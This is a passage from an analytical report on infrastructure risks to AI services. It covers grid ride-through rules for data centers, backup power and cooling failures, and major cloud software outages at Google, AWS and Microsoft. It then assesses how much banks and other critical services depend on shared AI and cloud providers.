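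This first set covers near-term steps for connecting large loads safely. A ride-through standard with its own voltage table is part of the second phase, which NERC (2026) plans to begin in 2027. NERC's large-load working group was drafting the formal request for it over the summer. Henry reports that a NERC white paper recommends starting from the Texas rule and making local changes where studies justify them.

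The first phase took about eight months from launch to filing. At the same speed, a second phase would reach FERC late in 2027. FERC would then review it, and owners would get time to adapt, so a national ride-through requirement is unlikely to apply to anyone before 2028.

### What happened with wind and solar

The nearest precedent is the regulation of inverters, the devices that connect solar farms, most modern wind farms and batteries to the grid. In August 2016 a wildfire in southern California caused a series of faults, and about 1,200 MW of solar power disconnected or stopped producing, largely because of how manufacturers had set the inverters. NERC published voluntary guidance in 2018. Similar events continued, and in October 2023 FERC ordered binding standards.

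FERC has since approved a ride-through standard for inverters. *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) lists it among standards taking effect in 2026 and 2027. By 7 August 2026 a revised version had passed its final ballot, and on 10 August NERC posted a guide on using discretion in enforcing the original. Registration also took time. In June 2024 FERC approved criteria that brought smaller wind and solar plants onto NERC's register, but 14 months later NERC was still asking FERC to approve matching definitions, according to *NERC Advances Inverter-Based Resource Registration With FERC Petition* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

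FERC issued its order on inverters seven years after the first major event, and a standard was in force after about ten. Regulators have moved faster on data centers, with two years between the first Virginia event and the order. They can copy from the inverter standards, and a much larger event has given them more reason to act. Voluntary guidance did not stop the inverter events, and it probably won't be enough for data centers either. The first binding standard may also need revising as soon as engineers try to apply it.

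The comparison with solar and wind is less encouraging about whether owners will accept the rules. Solar and wind owners sell power and expect grid rules to be part of the business, whereas data center owners are customers, and in Texas they disputed that the grid operator could regulate them. Their argument may be weaker nationally, because the federal law behind NERC's standards covers users of the high-voltage grid as well as its owners and operators.

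Northern Virginia's existing data centers won't have to ride through a fault until January 2028 at the earliest, and that date holds only if FERC accepts PJM's proposal without a longer transition. PJM expects up to 30,000 MW of additional computational load by 2030. Premise 3 is therefore well supported there for about the next year, except for any improvements that Dominion and individual owners make by agreement. In Texas, the rule should keep new sites from adding much to the danger, but exempt sites could remain vulnerable for as long as their equipment lasts. ERCOT's main protection against them is its authority to limit how much electricity they use.

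## Whether computing continues when grid power is lost

Ride-through rules keep load on the grid, but they don't settle whether a shared cause can stop the computing itself (premise 4). A data center that leaves the grid depends on its own batteries, generators and cooling. Since late 2024, faults in all three have interrupted widely used services.

### What users noticed in Virginia

No provider or news outlet seems to have linked the July 2026 event to a loss of service. Google Cloud's *Service Health* page lists incidents on 15 July and 20 August 2026 and none that began between those dates. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes none of its ten outages to the load loss. This evidence is limited, because Google's page doesn't cover Amazon or Microsoft, which also have large campuses in the area, and a list of the ten biggest outages would leave out a small one.

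Less is known about July 2024 and February 2025, because the published accounts cover only the grid.

The lack of reported service losses allows a rough upper bound on how often transfers fail. By the Wall Street Journal's counts, about 110 data centers were involved in those two events. If 3% of transfers ended in a service loss, there would be a 96% chance of at least one loss among 110, so the true rate is probably below 3% if none occurred. This bound assumes that someone would have reported a failure, and it covers only transfers where the grid recovered within two minutes. It also treats the sites as independent, so it is of little use for estimating the risk of a rare shared fault.

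### The first minutes on backup power

When grid power is lost, servers run on batteries until the generators start, so the servers stop at once if the batteries fail. On 29 March 2025, a Google Cloud zone in Columbus, Ohio, lost utility power and its UPS batteries failed. The outage lasted six hours and ten minutes and affected more than 20 services, according to TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted*. Sites that bought the same batteries at the same time could share a defect, though nothing suggests that this happened in Ohio.

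**Generators.** Before the batteries run out, a controller has to detect the loss of grid power, start the diesel engines, synchronize them and connect the load. This process failed on 20 October 2026 at a Google site in London, where the batteries last about five minutes (Google Cloud, 2026).

A generator test on 14 October revealed problems, so staff opened the breaker on feed B, one of the site's two incoming feeds, to make repairs. This left feed A carrying the whole load. At 6:53 a.m. on 20 October, an underground cable on feed A failed. The controllers were supposed to start the generators when both feeds were dead, but they never sent the start signal because the sensor on feed B was on the utility's side of the open breaker, where the voltage was still normal. The site had two controllers in case one failed, but both ran the same logic and read the same sensors. Staff tried to switch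 the load remotely, but the same sensor reading blocked them. The batteries were empty at 7:00.

Google then froze planned maintenance at sites with similar layouts and set out to check the controllers at other such sites that used the same manufacturer, evidently because it thought the flaw might exist elsewhere. A regional blackout would not trigger this flaw, however, because feed B would also be dead and the generators would start. Many sites could therefore share the flaw for years without failing together.

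The batteries that keep the servers running may not power the cooling. Google Cloud (2026) describes an incident at a data center in the Netherlands on 15 July 2026, a week before the largest Virginia event. A grid fault caused a 3-millisecond voltage drop, and the utility breakers on both feeds tripped. One of the two rotary UPS systems took over as intended. The other failed, and one row of racks lost power when it overloaded a breaker while switching to the working system.

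The same disturbance knocked the chiller controller offline, and the pumps that circulate chilled water did not restart. The spare cooling was unavailable because of construction work. About two hours later the hall reached 44°C and machines shut down. The disruption lasted almost 15 hours but affected few customers. As an interim repair, the facility team put the chiller controllers on a portable UPS.

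This case is the closest to the step that premise 4 requires. A voltage disturbance much shorter than the Virginia sags caused a service loss, but only because several other things had already gone wrong or went wrong at the same time. In both London and the Netherlands, planned work had removed part of the redundancy before the fault.

AI halls have less time to recover when cooling stops. Suppose, in round numbers, that a 100-kilowatt rack has 100 liters of water in its cooling loop and the pumps keep running but nothing removes the heat. The water would warm by 20°C in under a minute and a half. Robb (2026) writes in *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* that a brief cooling interruption can force GPU systems to slow down or stop. On 20 November 2026, CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, powered down some of its machines in one zone to reduce heat after a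 cooling fault, according to outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026). Six days later, outages.live reported that liquid-cooled GPU machines in one hall of the same zone might be unavailable.

Heat can also affect many sites at once. According to *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* (Hale, 2026), more than half of the world's data center capacity is at risk from rising temperatures, heat waves, drought or water stress, though "at risk" is a loose term. Operators design cooling for hot days, but a heat wave reduces the cooling margin at every site in a region on the days when grid operators are most likely to need those sites to run on their generators.

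**Fuel.** A large diesel generator burns about a quarter of a liter for each kilowatt-hour. Running the 3,800 MW that left the grid in July 2026 on generators for a full day would have taken about 23 million liters, or roughly 760 tanker loads of 30,000 liters. Operators store fuel on site, so they need deliveries only in a long blackout. Every site would then be calling the same suppliers, who may have no power themselves.

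Returning to grid power requires another switch, which can also fail. In the Netherlands, most of the facility returned automatically, but staff had to check two power panels by hand before they could restore the affected row. If many sites returned at once, demand on the grid would jump. Uptime Institute's *Draft grid rules position data centers as active grid participants* (2026) describes a July draft of NERC's first standards. Under the draft, grid operators would issue instructions for disconnecting and reconnecting, and at least one certified employee would have to be on site during a grid event.

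Restoring power does not immediately restore service. The London data halls were without power for 80 minutes, and Google needed almost five more hours to bring back 99.5% of its virtual machines. The sudden power loss had interrupted storage devices, and engineers kept other services offline until the storage had recovered.

### How often backup fails

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, publishes the most regular figures on outages. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) combines two surveys of operators with a list of 122 outages in 2025 that became public. In the larger survey, from spring 2025, half of the operators reported an impactful outage in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. One in ten of those outages was serious or severe, so about 5% of all operators surveyed had an outage of that severity.

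Power caused 45% of the most recent impactful outages, and no other cause, including cooling, exceeded 14%. The 45% comes from only 96 answers, so its margin of error is about ten points either way, and the fall from 54% a year earlier may be chance.

In early 2026 Uptime asked data center operators to name up to three main causes of their power-related outages. Of the 129 who answered, 39% named UPS failures, 34% named the transfer switches that move a site between the grid and its generators, and 28% named the generators. The equipment meant to protect a data center from grid failures is thus often a main cause of its power outages.

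None of this shows how likely a given transfer is to fail, because the surveys don't count successful transfers. The answers are also anonymous and depend on what each respondent knows. Donnellan and colleagues leave most large AI sites out of their analysis because the sites are too new. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* counts incidents in a register, while Uptime measures the share of operators affected, so rapid construction can push DCD's count up while Uptime's rate falls.

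### The CME halt

A data center can also lose service while the grid is working normally. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) reported that the futures exchange CME Group told clients at 9:41 p.m. Eastern time on 27 November 2025 that it had halted its markets. Cooling had failed at a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the chiller failure to a procedural error during maintenance and report that the outage lasted 11 hours.

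Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reported that CyrusOne first warned clients of problems at 4:19 a.m. Central time, more than 16 hours before the halt. CME had a backup site in the New York area, but Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the exchange chose not to move there because the available information suggested a brief outage. The backup may have been in good order, but CME underestimated how long the repair would take.

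Amazon's largest cloud region, in northern Virginia, had a smaller failure of the same kind on 7 May 2026. In status updates reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), Amazon attributed it to rising temperatures in a single data center, where some machines lost power. The Stack reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halted trading. The failure caused more visible disruption than the July event in which 3,800 MW of load in Virginia moved to backup power.

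### Moving the work elsewhere

Cloud companies protect customers from such failures by keeping copies of their work in several places. They group buildings into availability zones, each with its own power and cooling, and several nearby zones make up a region. If a customer has copies in two zones and one loses a building, the work can switch to the surviving copy, which is called failover. Zones in one region are usually close enough for the same voltage sag to affect them all, so customers need a copy in another region to be protected from a regional blackout.

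The October outage disabled one of the three zones in Google's London region, and some services handled the failover well. Dataflow sent new batch jobs elsewhere within about a minute, and databases with copies in other zones and enough capacity there switched over as designed. But the displaced work overloaded the two healthy zones, and software in those zones kept calling components in the failed one. Apigee X stores three copies of its data so that it can keep running if any one zone fails, but a scheduling error had put two of the three in the zone that failed, and the service returned errors for more than seven hours. Customers who had nothing in the failed building were affected too.

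ChatGPT's outage on 26 December 2024 involved a whole region. More than 90% of requests to ChatGPT and several other products failed, and ChatGPT took seven hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. OpenAI traced the outage to a power failure at a cloud provider's data center but didn't name the provider. It was probably Microsoft, since Ittefaq, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reported that Microsoft had found a "power issue" at a North American site, although the article dates the outage to 11 December.

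OpenAI had copies of its databases around the world, but only its cloud provider could switch a whole region's databases to those copies, and it had to do so by hand. The two companies switched some of them, and the rest came back only when the region recovered. One OpenAI service that returns text from its models was unaffected, so at least some of the models were still running. ChatGPT failed because it lost ordinary databases, so spare GPUs would not have kept it running. OpenAI said it would add its own layer between its products and the databases so that it could switch faster.

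Power and cooling faults have mostly stopped one building at a time. The clearest recent case of one cause stopping several was an act of war, the March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon has since told customers that it can't restore data they held only in the Bahrain region, because the damage there covered several availability zones, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). For accidental faults, premise 4 is well supported for single buildings but only weakly for many buildings at once. A long regional blackout would be a much harder test than any of the Virginia events, because every site would need its generators to start and its fuel to last.

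### Three regions at 80%

Even when the data and software are ready to move, the work can move only if another region has free processors. Suppose a company runs an AI service from three regions, each handling 80 units of work an hour out of a possible 100. If one region fails, the other two have room for only 40 of its 80 units. The remaining 40, a sixth of the service's total work, cannot run.

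If the company queues the extra work and the failed region stays down for six hours, about as long as the London disruption, the backlog reaches 240 units. Once all three regions are running again, they have 60 spare units of capacity an hour, so clearing the backlog takes another four hours. In practice, many users would give up, and others would keep retrying and add to the load.

The spare capacity a company needs depends on how many regions share the work.

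| Equal regions | Highest use at which the rest can absorb the loss of one | Work with nowhere to go at 80% use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 38% |
| 3 | 67% | 17% |
| 4 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 80% | None |

To run safely with three regions, the company would need 20% more processors for the same work. That is expensive when the processors are scarce GPUs that could be earning money. Epoch AI puts average power use at AI sites at 60 to 80% of capacity, though this is only a rough guide to how busy the chips are. If chip use is in the same range, three regions could absorb the loss of one at 60% but not at 80%.

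Unlike banks and hospitals, AI companies can pause training to free computing capacity for users. If a quarter of the work in each region were training, the work for users would total 180 units, and two regions could handle all of it. This works only if the training chips already hold the right models and can serve the public. A company that rents GPUs also can't pause a training run that belongs to another customer.

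A training run usually can't move to another site during an outage, because it needs tens of thousands of linked GPUs free at once in one place, along with a copy of its saved progress. Donnellan and colleagues report that companies built some large training sites quickly, on designs like those of cryptocurrency mines and with relatively little backup power, although newer sites seem to have more. When such a site loses power, the developer loses the work since the last save and must wait for the site to recover. This could be expensive, but people using a finished model in another region would not notice.

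## Cloud outages caused by shared software

Separate batteries and chillers usually confine a power or cooling fault to one building. But a cloud company runs the same programs in all its regions, so one defect can cut off users on several continents while every building still has power.

The programs that matter most here make up the control plane. They determine who may use a service, where traffic goes and when new servers start. Customers' work, such as returning a web page or running an AI model, happens on the data plane. An application can usually run for a while without the control plane, but according to BTW Media, a technology news site, it becomes brittle once it needs a new machine, a credential or a failover.

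### One change copied to every region

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud failed in all its regions almost at once. The outage affected Ventrata because its web checkout and payments rely on Google. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's incident report.

Google uses a program called Service Control to check that each request to its cloud services is authorized and within the customer's quota. Each region runs its own copy with its own database, which should keep a fault in one region from reaching the others. But quotas apply worldwide, so Google copies every policy change to all the databases within seconds.

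Google added new quota checks on 29 May and released the code one region at a time. The release caused no failures because the new code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change was made during the release. The code couldn't handle missing data, and it had no feature flag, a switch that would have let engineers turn it on for a few users first.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the system and reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, restarted, read them again and crashed again.

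Engineers found the cause in 10 minutes. They used a built-in off switch to disable the new checks, and finished applying it everywhere 40 minutes after the start. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a larger region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's outage status page had also failed, so Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began.

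The Google Cloud failure did not directly affect virtual machines that were already running, but several of Google's database and data-analysis services had outages, and many products that depend on them failed or worked only intermittently, according to SiliconANGLE's *Identity and access management failure in Google Cloud* (2025). The failure also disrupted parts of Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, so some of Cloudflare's customers were relying on Google without having chosen to.

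### Dependence on one region

Amazon's outage four months later lasted much longer but stayed mostly in one region, northern Virginia. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, describes it in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address directory.

AWS updates its DNS records automatically. One program, the planner, writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three others, the enactors, copy the latest plan into DNS. The enactors run in separate availability zones, so that losing one zone doesn't stop the updates. Late on 19 October 2025, two of them collided:

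1. One enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow enactor, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the DNS record for DynamoDB's address in northern Virginia became empty. The deletion also left the system in a state that none of its enactors, the programs that update these records, could change, so engineers had to repair it by hand. AWS ran several enactors for reliability, but the fault could happen only because there was more than one.

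Engineers restored the address at 2:25 a.m., but by then other systems had failed. AWS keeps a lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. Many leases had expired, and when DynamoDB came back, the lease manager tried to renew them all. There were so many that each attempt timed out before it finished and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for ending it. Engineers limited new work and restarted machines, and the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

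The next backlog was in applying network settings to new servers. Health checks tested these servers before their connections were ready and often marked healthy ones as faulty, so load balancers (which spread traffic over many machines) took them out of service. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. The address had been missing for a little over two and a half hours, and the last main services recovered at 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after it was restored.

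Users lost access to ChatGPT, the AI search service Perplexity, Snapchat and the payment app Venmo, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). The outage also affected Amazon's AI assistant, Alexa+. PPC Land reported trouble in 142 AWS services and at the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood. Servers that customers had started before the outage kept running throughout.

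AWS's isolation between regions mostly worked. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although they fell out of sync with the originals in Virginia. But some customers in other regions couldn't sign in to AWS's management console. In every region, some users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, couldn't run queries for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift look up their login details in northern Virginia.

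The damage came mainly from the concentration of customers in one region. Of the 18 major incidents since 2011 for which AWS lists a public summary, 11 were in northern Virginia, formerly called the "US East" region. The region is also AWS's largest, so this count doesn't show that it is less reliable than others, but a fault there reaches more customers than the same fault elsewhere.

### A bug that needed a busy day

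The largest software outage of 2026 hit Microsoft 365, a suite of email and office services. It began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Within about an hour, users in 74 countries and territories had reported problems (Spiker, 2026, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*).

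In July, Microsoft had updated its network gateways, the servers through which users reach their mailboxes. The update contained a defect that, under heavy load, made processor cores wait for one another until the server ran out of computing power and memory. Testing missed the defect because it is worse on newer machines with more cores, and Microsoft had focused its load tests on weaker ones (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

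Three conditions coincided on 12 November. About 15 hours earlier, Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved its traffic to the gateways that also carried email. Nearly 14% of gateway capacity was out of service, which increased the load on each remaining server by about 16%. North American traffic then reached its daily peak. Microsoft (2026) wrote in its final report that this combination was within normal limits and would have been harmless without the defect.

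When a gateway stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to healthy ones, and the extra load triggered the defect there too. Over four-fifths of the gateways stopped working in under two hours, and the rest would then have faced about five times their normal share of traffic. Restarted servers failed again under the waiting traffic, and Constantin reports that Microsoft had not designed its automatic recovery for so broad a failure. Its usual rollback tools were also of little use because the change was months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier Windows code.

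Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, was among the services affected. Haranas also lists OpenAI and Anthropic as affected, along with police departments and schools, but doesn't say whether ChatGPT or Claude had trouble or only the companies' staff did. The chief executive of a partner company told CRN, Haranas's publication, that customers had lost "millions and millions of dollars".

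### Why recovery takes longer than the repair

In all three outages, traffic that had built up during the fault kept services down after engineers had found the cause. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. If users' programs immediately retry each failed request three times, a complete failure raises traffic to 320 requests a second. The repaired service then receives more than three times what it can handle and fails again.

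The standard remedy is randomized backoff, in which each program waits longer after every failure and the waits are partly random so that programs don't all retry at once. Google admitted that Service Control lacked it and promised to check its other systems. AWS is improving its controls so that they accept less new work as the queue grows.

Automatic repair can also do harm, because it acts on what it detects and can be wrong everywhere at once. In February 2026, a Cloudflare job meant to remove unused blocks of internet addresses treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. According to Haranas, it withdrew about 1,100 blocks, roughly a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare, and the disruption lasted six hours. Blank policy fields at Google and an empty address record at Amazon had also preceded much larger failures. A simple safeguard would be for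 automated systems to stop when data is missing.

AWS has since decided to cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The cap leaves some faulty machines in service, but that does less damage than removing most of the healthy ones.

### What staged rollout can catch

Providers limit the damage from bad changes by releasing them to a few machines, then one region, then the rest, with a pause at each stage. This works when the fault appears during a pause. Google released its code in stages in May 2025, but the fault was triggered two weeks later by a policy change with blank fields, which Google did not stage. The off switch was ready after about 25 minutes, so if Google had sent the policy change to one region and waited half an hour, the switch would have been available before any other region received the change.

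Google has promised to spread such data gradually, even where instant updates would be better for business, and to put new code for critical programs behind flags that are off by default. It will also make Service Control "fail open", so that requests go through if a check breaks. Some customers might then temporarily exceed their quotas, but that is much better than refusing everyone.

Bad changes can cause outages even when a cloud provider requires staged release. After an earlier storage outage, Microsoft changed its deployment tools to enforce staged release for both code and configuration. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration change to part of its Azure cloud still disrupted services for 8 hours and 20 minutes, according to the times in Microsoft's service alert *MO1181369* (2025). CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reported that an airline, an airport and a telecommunications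 company were among those affected.

A staged rollout would not have caught the July 2026 defect either, because no company waits three months between stages. Better tests might have, since the bug was easier to trigger on the newer machines that Microsoft tested less. Some of Microsoft's planned repairs run into 2027, and others have no scheduled date.

The AWS fault involved no new software release. AWS turned off the planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw, presumably because other regions ran the same programs. The flaw therefore probably existed in many regions, but the chance timing that triggered it occurred in only one.

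There is also evidence that regions can contain a failure. On 20 August 2026, planned work on fiber-optic cables reduced the capacity between Google's data centers in Oregon. Automatic rerouting failed, and programs repeating their requests added to the congestion. Services there were disrupted for 2 hours and 22 minutes, but Google Cloud reported that all its other regions remained fully operational. This was an easier test of containment than the June 2025 outage, because the fault began in one region's cables and not in data shared by all regions.

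Outsiders cannot calculate how well staging works overall because cloud providers report the bad changes that got through but rarely the ones they stopped.

### Three AI services in one morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours of each other. The companies gave different explanations, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about 34 minutes, though ChatGPT had more errors later. Anthropic cited an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing center and apologized to its "impacted compute partners", whom Xinhua doesn't name. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

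No company has confirmed a shared cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether there was one. If each service independently had problems 1% of the time, all three would have them at once for about one hour per century. If Grok and Claude failed together because of a shared fault, an unrelated ChatGPT problem could overlap with theirs for up to about an hour per year. The 1% is illustrative, and coincidences are more likely on busy weekday mornings. Even so, a fault shared by two of the services plus a separate error at OpenAI is more plausible than three unrelated failures. That explanation would require Anthropic to have been one of the affected partners, which neither company appears to have confirmed.

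If that is what happened, AI companies that compete for customers can still fail together because they rent the same computers.

### Software faults and voltage sags

In the software outages, as in the July 2026 load loss in Virginia, a weakness in working equipment went unnoticed until an ordinary event exposed it.

| Event | Shared weakness | Trigger | Where it spread | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
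| Virginia, July 2026 | Backup controls that react alike | Voltage sags from one line | Two counties | Up to half an hour |
| Google, June 2025 | Code that couldn't handle blank data | A policy change | Every region | 40 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Amazon, October 2025 | A timing flaw in DNS automation | One slow program | Mostly one region | About 14.5 hours |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | A Windows defect in gateway servers | Heavy load with less capacity | 74 countries and territories | Nearly 24 hours |

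The two failures also had similar feedback loops. In PJM's account of the Virginia event, each site that disconnected raised the voltage at the others until more of them disconnected. At Microsoft, each server that stopped added traffic to the remaining servers.

Google could have sent its policy change to one region first. No one can introduce a voltage sag gradually, and the same is true of the North American working day, which triggered Microsoft's outage. Engineers therefore have to change how systems respond to these triggers. Ride-through rules do this for data centers, and randomized backoff does it for software. Data center owners can still update their own settings one site at a time and avoid giving every site the same thresholds.

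Software faults support premise 4, that a shared cause can stop the computing itself, better than power or cooling failures do. The Google and Microsoft faults cut off users in many places at once, while the Virginia event has no reported service loss. The evidence is limited, though, because Google's and Amazon's running servers mostly kept working and engineers restored nearly everything within about a day. None of these faults destroyed customers' data in many regions, which would have been far worse.

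A voltage sag affects neighboring sites regardless of who owns them, while a software fault can affect one company's sites on different continents. Keeping a copy of the work in a distant region may therefore not protect against a software fault. Customers need a second provider for that, and the Cloudflare failures of June 2025 show that they also need to check whose cloud that provider uses.

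## Critical services that rely on the same AI providers

Premise 5 is that critical services rely on the same computing and have no ready substitute. A service depends on AI if, without it, the service fails or gets much worse within a stated time. Many banks, hospitals and government offices use AI, but they don't necessarily depend on it in this sense. The time matters because the accidental outages of 2025 and 2026 ended within about a day, so a hospital that could manage for a week without its AI tools would have kept running through all of them.

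The times in this table are rough judgments, and real organizations will differ.

| Use of AI | What happens without it | Time until serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | Staff read the reports | Days or longer |
| Drafting a doctor's notes during a visit | The doctor types them and appointments run late | Hours |
| Answering a bank's customers | Callers wait for a person | Hours, or minutes if someone has stolen a card |
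| Checking card payments for fraud | The bank refuses payments or lets them through unchecked | Seconds |

Fraud checks can tolerate the least delay, but they typically use older statistical models that banks and card networks run themselves, so an outage at OpenAI or Anthropic would not stop them.

### How far UK finance depends on AI

Finance has better figures on AI use than other sectors because British regulators survey it every two years. The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) report *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) covers 196 firms, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of them use AI. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% were using agents, or planned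 to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes.

Outside suppliers provided 53% of UK financial firms' high-materiality AI systems, up from 35% in 2024, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. High materiality roughly means that a failure would seriously hurt the business or its customers. The number of these systems rose, so the number from outside suppliers must have grown by more than half. Firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as high materiality, down from 16% in 2024, so the total number of AI systems must have more than doubled. Some of this growth may be due to different firms answering in the two years.

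Important systems from outside suppliers still make up only about 4% of the AI systems that firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they had deep knowledge of the AI they bought, compared with 77% for the AI they built. Critical dependence on outside suppliers was a high or severe concern for 40% of firms, and 63% expected it to be one within three years.

There is much less evidence about hospitals, government and emergency services. In November 2026 a House of Lords report described weaknesses in Britain's critical infrastructure, cloud services and emergency planning, according to DIGIT's *Are We Unprepared For Major Cyber Disruption?* (2026). The report covered cyber disruption in general, so it provides little evidence of how many of these services would struggle without AI.

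### What lies underneath an AI product

A company that buys an AI product also relies on the model's developer, the cloud provider that runs the model, the chips that provider uses, and the location of its data centers.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had about 88% of the market for business access to AI models. That figure is a year old and covers mostly American buyers. In UK finance, the three largest model suppliers accounted for 44% of reported supplier relationships, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

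In the same 2024 survey, the three largest cloud suppliers accounted for 73% of reported relationships, and by 2026 the top three had 79%. These figures count relationships, so a small trial counts as much as a system that handles every payment, and a bank with contracts at two clouds counts twice. They show that the market is concentrated, but they don't measure how many banks would have to stop work if one cloud failed.

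The AI Consortium is a panel of bankers, technologists and academics that advises British regulators. One of its working groups informally surveyed its members' professional contacts and found limited alternatives for both models and computing, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). This is weak evidence, though it agrees with the larger survey about clouds.

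NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced ones, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Chip production is probably the most concentrated layer of the AI supply chain. If TSMC's factories stopped, the chips already in use would keep running, but new data centers would fall behind schedule over the following months.

Amazon's October 2025 outage in northern Virginia disrupted ChatGPT, Perplexity and Alexa+, which are made by three different companies.

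AI developers have since spread their work over more clouds. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft alone and has added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, while Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One cloud's failure is now less likely to shut either developer down completely, but the two have more suppliers in common. If two developers each rented from a different cloud, losing one cloud would stop one developer but not the other. If each instead split its work evenly between the two clouds, the same failure would halve the capacity of both, and customers who kept one developer as a backup for the other would find both short of capacity.

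Customers can't easily check whether two AI services would fail together, because developers don't publish which cloud or region serves a given customer. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog critical of AI, makes this point and argues that nobody who pays for two services can tell, though it offers little evidence of its own.

### Disruption so far

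The clearest harm to a bank came from a cloud failure that did not involve AI. On 20 October a Google Cloud failure in London disrupted Revolut's app, card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals, according to *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speech from the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20. Several other financial institutions also had trouble. This was evidently the power failure in which the backup generators never received a start signal. Revolut has no branches, so a fault in one building left its customers unable to pay by card or withdraw cash, which meets the definition of dependence within minutes.

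The FSB speech also cites the faulty CrowdStrike security update that crashed computers around the world in July 2024. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully and colleagues (2025) found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could observe. So about a third of these hospitals relied on the same supplier closely enough for its mistake to affect them. The outage did not involve AI, and the data centers were working normally.

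Cases in which an AI model's outage stopped a bank, hospital or emergency service are hard to find, but researchers have measured smaller effects. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume in US shares fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with fresh news, though the market kept working. Some investors were evidently using ChatGPT to interpret the news and delayed or abandoned trades when it was unavailable.

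In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after a ruling by the country's privacy regulator. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while people in Italy turned to tools that get around such blocks. But when they repeated the study with about 36,000 programmers, less experienced programmers briefly produced more without ChatGPT, and experienced ones slowed down on routine tasks. The effect of losing AI was therefore uncertain even in the field that had adopted it fastest. Programmers rely on AI far more now than they did in 2023, so neither result is a good guide to an outage today.

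Recent outages have been short and partial. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) recorded unusually many errors in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for 4 hours and 24 minutes. The site never rated the incident as more severe than some users reporting problems. Two days earlier, IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) recorded 1 hour and 18 minutes of errors across Anthropic's models. A business could have waited out either outage unless it used the AI in a process that can't pause.

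### When users switch to a rival

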